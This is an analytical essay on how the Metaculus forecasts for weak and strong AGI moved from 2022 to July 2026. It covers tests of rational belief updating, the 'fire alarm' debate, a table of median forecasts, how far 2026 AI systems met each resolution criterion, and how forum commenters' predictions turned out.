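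The same rule limits how often large changes should happen. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance should expect at most a 50% chance of ever raising that to 50% or more, since otherwise the average of their future probabilities would exceed 25%. On 20 April 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance to weak AGI by 2026 and to AGI by 2032. Eleven months later, its medians were mid-2025 and 2033, so its probabilities for roughly the same dates had risen from about 25% to 50%. A change that large could have had up to a 50% chance of happening even if the crowd updated well, so the fall from April 2022 to March 2023 is no evidence of bad updating.

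A sharper test uses the whole path of a forecast. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two fair coins. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. Forecasters who habitually move more than their initial uncertainty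 are reacting to noise, and those who habitually move less are ignoring evidence.

By this measure, more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events in a tournament between 2011 and 2014 moved their forecasts about 20% too much. On Betfair, a betting exchange, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal for sports events. If Metaculus resembles the tournament, its users would be changing their forecasts too much, which differs from the slowness that Yudkowsky saw. The test can show that a single forecast moved too much, but a single series of small movements isn't enough to show that a forecast moved too little.

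Grilo had applied the test to Metaculus in the same analysis that produced the accuracy figures for AI questions. Across 199 AI questions, the average movement in the second half of each question's life was 0.0219, and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0144. The crowd moved about 50% more than it should have, but the difference was not statistically significant, so Grilo could not reject sound updating.

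His sample also included questions about numbers and dates, where the test doesn't work in the form used for yes-or-no questions. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can come from correct updating if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Testing such a sequence also requires knowing how the forecaster's variance changed, which a list of medians doesn't show. A proper test would track, from day to day, the crowd's probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, such as 2030.

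Forecasters may also have moved too much at one time and too little at another. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. The weak AGI question could be an example. Its median fell by about a decade in April 2022 in response to papers that Alexander thought were no more important than several earlier ones, but nine days after ChatGPT's release it was only slightly earlier than in October. This assumes the papers were weak evidence and ChatGPT was strong evidence, and Yudkowsky, for one, would say that neither should have been news.

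### Was it a fire alarm?

Leong's question about a "fire alarm" referred to Yudkowsky's essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He argued that no event would do this for AGI.

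Ben Pace, replying to Leong, thought the Metaculus dates were obviously not an alarm, because most governments had never heard of the site. Akram Choudhary objected that an alarm still rings if everyone in the room is deaf. Pace answered that people on LessWrong use the analogy for the effect an alarm has on people. Yudkowsky used it the same way, so Pace was right by Yudkowsky's definition. Lech Mazur suggested that governments might pay more attention to a YouGov poll from April 2023, in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. On the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn thought the alarm had been ringing since 2017 at DeepMind or 2020 at OpenAI, and that some people already found it deafening.

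The anonymous LessWrong user of April 2022 had asked the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Commenters replied that the post contained no plan and that crying wolf does harm. In a notice dated 10 April, attached to *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), the user called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised to everyone, but stood by their view of how probable roughly human-level AI was. Three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right and its critics wrong.

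## What happened to the forecasts and the criteria after March 2023

By July 2026, neither question had resolved. The median for weak AGI had moved to September 2027, more than two years later than the mid-2025 forecast in Leong's post. The median for AGI had moved earlier, from about 2033 to November 2030.

### The medians since the post

Most of the forecasts below come from archived copies of the two Metaculus pages. The July 2023 forecast comes from The Decoder, and the March 2026 forecasts come from Longterm Wiki. Brackets show the range covering the middle half of predictions, where known.

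| Date of reading | Weak AGI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | mid-2025 | 2033 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | May 2027 (October 2025 to January 2031) | 2031 |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 (September 2025 to May 2029) | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
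| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The early 2025 reading for weak AGI has no exact date, but Anthony's question had 1,581 forecasters at the time, compared with 1,531 in December 2024 and 1,663 in July 2025.

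The expected wait for weak AGI, from the date of each reading to the median forecast date, hardly changed for three years, as the median moved later by roughly as much time as had passed. The wait was about 2.3 years in March 2023, 2.5 in December 2024, and 2.0 in both October 2025 and June 2026. It became clearly shorter only in July 2026, when it was 1.1 years.

The strong median was more erratic. It was 2033 when Leong posted, had moved to April 2030 by February 2025, and was back at 2033 that October. In June 2026, after three years of progress in AI, it was February 2033, the same year as Leong's figure, but within a month it had moved more than two years earlier.

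The weak question evidently drew more attention from forecasters that summer. It gained about 25 comments between late March and the June reading on Metaculus, and 65 more by the July reading. AI had just proved dozens of obscure theorems. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster decided in the summer that this prediction had failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

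Neither AGI question has a condition about proving theorems. Forecasters could still have had good reason to react if they thought that AI this capable would soon speed up research on robots too. Or they may have been answering the question in the title rather than its detailed criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the strong question from 26 February 2026, gives some evidence for the second explanation. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors" that could move a forecast. A Chinese war with Taiwan had 83 votes and strong American regulation had 50. Other entries concerned funding, electricity supply and long chains of actions by AI agents. None of the eight factors in the copy mentioned the model car or the Turing test. However, the people who vote on factors may not be the few dozen whose recent forecasts carry much of the weight.

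### Why a date can keep receding

A forecaster can say every year that an event is two years away without making a mistake, even though this makes the forecast look bad.

Suppose that in any year in which weak AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has a 30% chance of arriving. The chance that it is still missing after t years is then 0.7^t, and the median is the t at which this equals one half:

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.7 ≈ 1.94 years

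In March 2023, this forecaster's median is early March 2025. If the event hasn't happened by March 2026, the forecaster still sees a 30% chance per year, so the median is about February 2028. It has moved three years later even though the forecaster's yearly estimate hasn't changed. The median stays 1.94 years away until the event happens.

Such a run of slipping dates is not unusual. At 30% a year, the chance of the question still being open in July 2026, about 3.3 years after Leong's post, was 0.7^3.3, or 31%. After ten years it would be less than 3%, and a question still open then would be good reason to doubt the 30%.

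The actual weak forecast behaved much like this for three years. But a steady yearly chance means that passing the tests becomes no more likely as time goes on. That would be strange for the language tests, given how fast language models improved. It makes more sense if the main obstacle was that somebody had to decide to run the tests on one system, which may be no more likely in one year than in the next.

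Missing one median is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time. If one person gave weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2025 and another gave it 10%, they gave 50% and 90% chances that it wouldn't. It didn't arrive by then, which favours the second forecast by 1.8 to 1. A reader who had trusted both people equally should now think it 64% likely that the second had the better forecast.

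Later forecasts add less to this than their number suggests. The crowd's forecasts from December 2024, July 2025 and August 2025 each gave a 25% chance by a date that has also passed, but they overlapped and concerned the same event, so they can't count as three independent misses. The missed median also can't show why the question stayed open, so one has to look at the tests to find out.

### The weak tests in 2026

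In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions for weak AGI as met, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a test equivalent to the Loebner Prize.

These are three systems, and the question requires a single one. A newer model can presumably do whatever an older one from the same company could, so the gap is probably in testing rather than ability. But Mollick's individual entries also need some qualification.

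**Winograd schemas.** GPT-3 should not be credited with meeting this criterion, which requires a score of 90%. It scored just under 90% on the original schemas but only 77.7% on WinoGrande, the harder set that the question names as an example, according to OpenAI's paper on the model. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, and people score about 94%. Current models are so much better at language that one of them would very likely pass, but developers have mostly stopped reporting WinoGrande in favour of harder benchmarks.

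**SAT mathematics.** GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile, and 600 would have been enough. OpenAI supplied the questions as text, with pictures where needed, while the condition allows only images of the exam pages. That requirement is very unlikely to stop a model in 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The old limit on SAT exams in the training data, if still applied, would be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

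**The Turing test.** Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiment behind Mollick's third entry and published it in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a particular human persona, and 36% of the time when they didn't.

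GPT-4.5 thus did what a Loebner silver medallist had to do, since the judges mistook the real person for the machine more than half the time. But the judges were students and paid online participants, while Metaculus administrators had in mind well-informed adversaries. Someone who knows how language models fail would ask different questions. Five minutes also allows only a handful of messages. This condition is arguably met, but an administrator could reasonably decide either way.

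The same model passed or failed depending on whether it was instructed to adopt a persona, which also supports the earlier point about commercial chatbots.

Most people who follow the weak question blame its *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement for keeping it open. A trader on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the "unified system" rule. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an account of testing OpenAI's computer-using agent on games in 2025, also singles out the game requirement and describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020.

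The reason for that date is Agent57, a DeepMind program. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, noted that it beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark, including this one. But Agent57 could only play games, and it needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the baseline on every game, while the question allows 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames. In 2022 Steven Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the number to 390 million, which is still 18 times the limit. Beating the human baseline also doesn't require visiting all 24 rooms.

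In 2022, specialised programs that started from scratch learned too slowly to meet the limit on hours of play. A general model in 2026 starts with a large advantage because its training data, which the condition doesn't restrict, covers keys, ladders and skulls and probably includes guides to the game.

The closest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. However, these games pause until the player moves, while *Montezuma's Revenge* keeps running, and jumping a moment too late can be fatal. A model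 that thinks for several seconds about each move may therefore fail even if it understands the game perfectly.

Long games cause other problems. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reported on a 141-hour Minecraft test in which Astra got further than any other AI had, but grew potatoes for hours after an exploding monster destroyed its progress.

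Forecasters on a related question thought the Atari game was nearly solved. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) requires learning the game in less than 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time the weak AGI question allows. In November 2025 its median forecast was April 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weak AGI. Only 62 people had forecast it, and some of their forecasts may have been old, but the gap suggests that forecasters expected a good part of the delay to come from combining all the required abilities in one system and having someone demonstrate it.

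### The strong tests in 2026

The strong list has two conditions that AI has met or could probably meet with little effort. One is based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In December 2023, Google reported an average of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that sampled many answers to each question. Later models passed 90% without that method. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), a separate question on the same test, was still open in July 2025, either because its terms were stricter than a 90% average or because nobody had got round to resolving it.

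The APPS programming problems are in a similar position to WinoGrande. Developers now report results on harder tests, and AI has improved on those faster than forecasters expected. Todd predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 53% a year before that. That result makes 90% on interview-level problems plausible for a current model, but it isn't a score on APPS.

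The two-hour Turing test is much harder than the one GPT-4.5 passed because it lasts 24 times as long and the judges are trying to identify the machine. For Turing's original test, AGI Society could cite results only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra, and nobody knows how Astra would do.

For robotics, however, inability is the more likely explanation for the missing result. AGI Society's list of published results for Astra covers reasoning, browsing, computer use, programming, science and office work, but nothing with a robot. To build the Ferrari, a machine would have to find small parts, hold them without damaging them, join them in the right order and notice when one doesn't fit. A language model could probably explain every step of the manual today, but carrying out the steps requires hands and the ability to control them. A laboratory with a robot that could do it would have good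 reason to publish a video, so the lack of one is stronger evidence of inability than the lack of a recent WinoGrande score.

This may be why the gap between the two questions has stayed so wide. If the strong question depends mostly on robotics, proofs of famous theorems should move its forecast only a little. The July 2026 drop of 27 months is hard to reconcile with that, unless forecasters had also seen encouraging progress in robotics or expected AI to do the research.

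### How the commenters' predictions turned out

Gabe M extrapolated to dates in October 2023 and October 2025, and both were far too early. In October 2025 the median was still more than seven years away. dsj's suggestion that the forecast might just stay at 2033 was much closer. The median was again in 2033 in October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026, although it also moved to 2030 twice.

The boldest forecast in the EA Forum discussion came from a user called titotal, two days after Leong's post. Titotal predicted that AGI would not arrive within ten years and that, if it came at all, it would be decades away. Titotal also predicted an AI bubble in the next couple of years, like the dot-com boom, which would burst or die down once people saw how badly deep learning does without enormous datasets. AI would fail to take hold where errors cause serious damage, and titotal cited self-driving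 cars as an example of such difficulties.

In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard replied that it was too early to tell about the bubble but that the prediction "still looks good". This was fair, but the absence of AGI after two and a half years was only weak evidence for titotal's view over the crowd's, because the crowd that expected AGI in 2033 did not expect it by 2025 either.

The evidence of 2026 is more informative, and much of it goes against titotal. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd found that they had already reached $100 billion by July. This growth is evidence against a fading boom, but it doesn't rule out a crash in share prices, because investors can overpay for a growing company. The claim about datasets has held up worst. AI had solved hundreds of previously unsolved mathematical problems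 by October, although there is no large collection of solutions to such problems. Astra had not seen the ARC-AGI-3 games before, either. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and the company publishes comparisons of their crash rates with those of human drivers.

People disagree about whether the prediction for AGI itself has already failed. After Astra's release, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. It also warned against adding together the abilities of different systems. For instance, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

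In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, called the model impressive but denied that its ARC-AGI score proved AGI. He expected it to fail often on open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be checked. This is a narrower version of titotal's objection. Good results in mathematics don't refute it, because proofs are among the easiest answers to check. It also fits the lack of large effects on GDP and employment so far.

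Titotal's ten years run until March 2033. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that the head of Google DeepMind expected AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months happens in six to eighteen. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's forecast gives a range from 2028 to 2035, though the rule may not hold over a period this much longer. The July 2026 Metaculus forecast puts the chance of AGI, including the robotics requirement, before titotal's deadline at between 50% and 75%.
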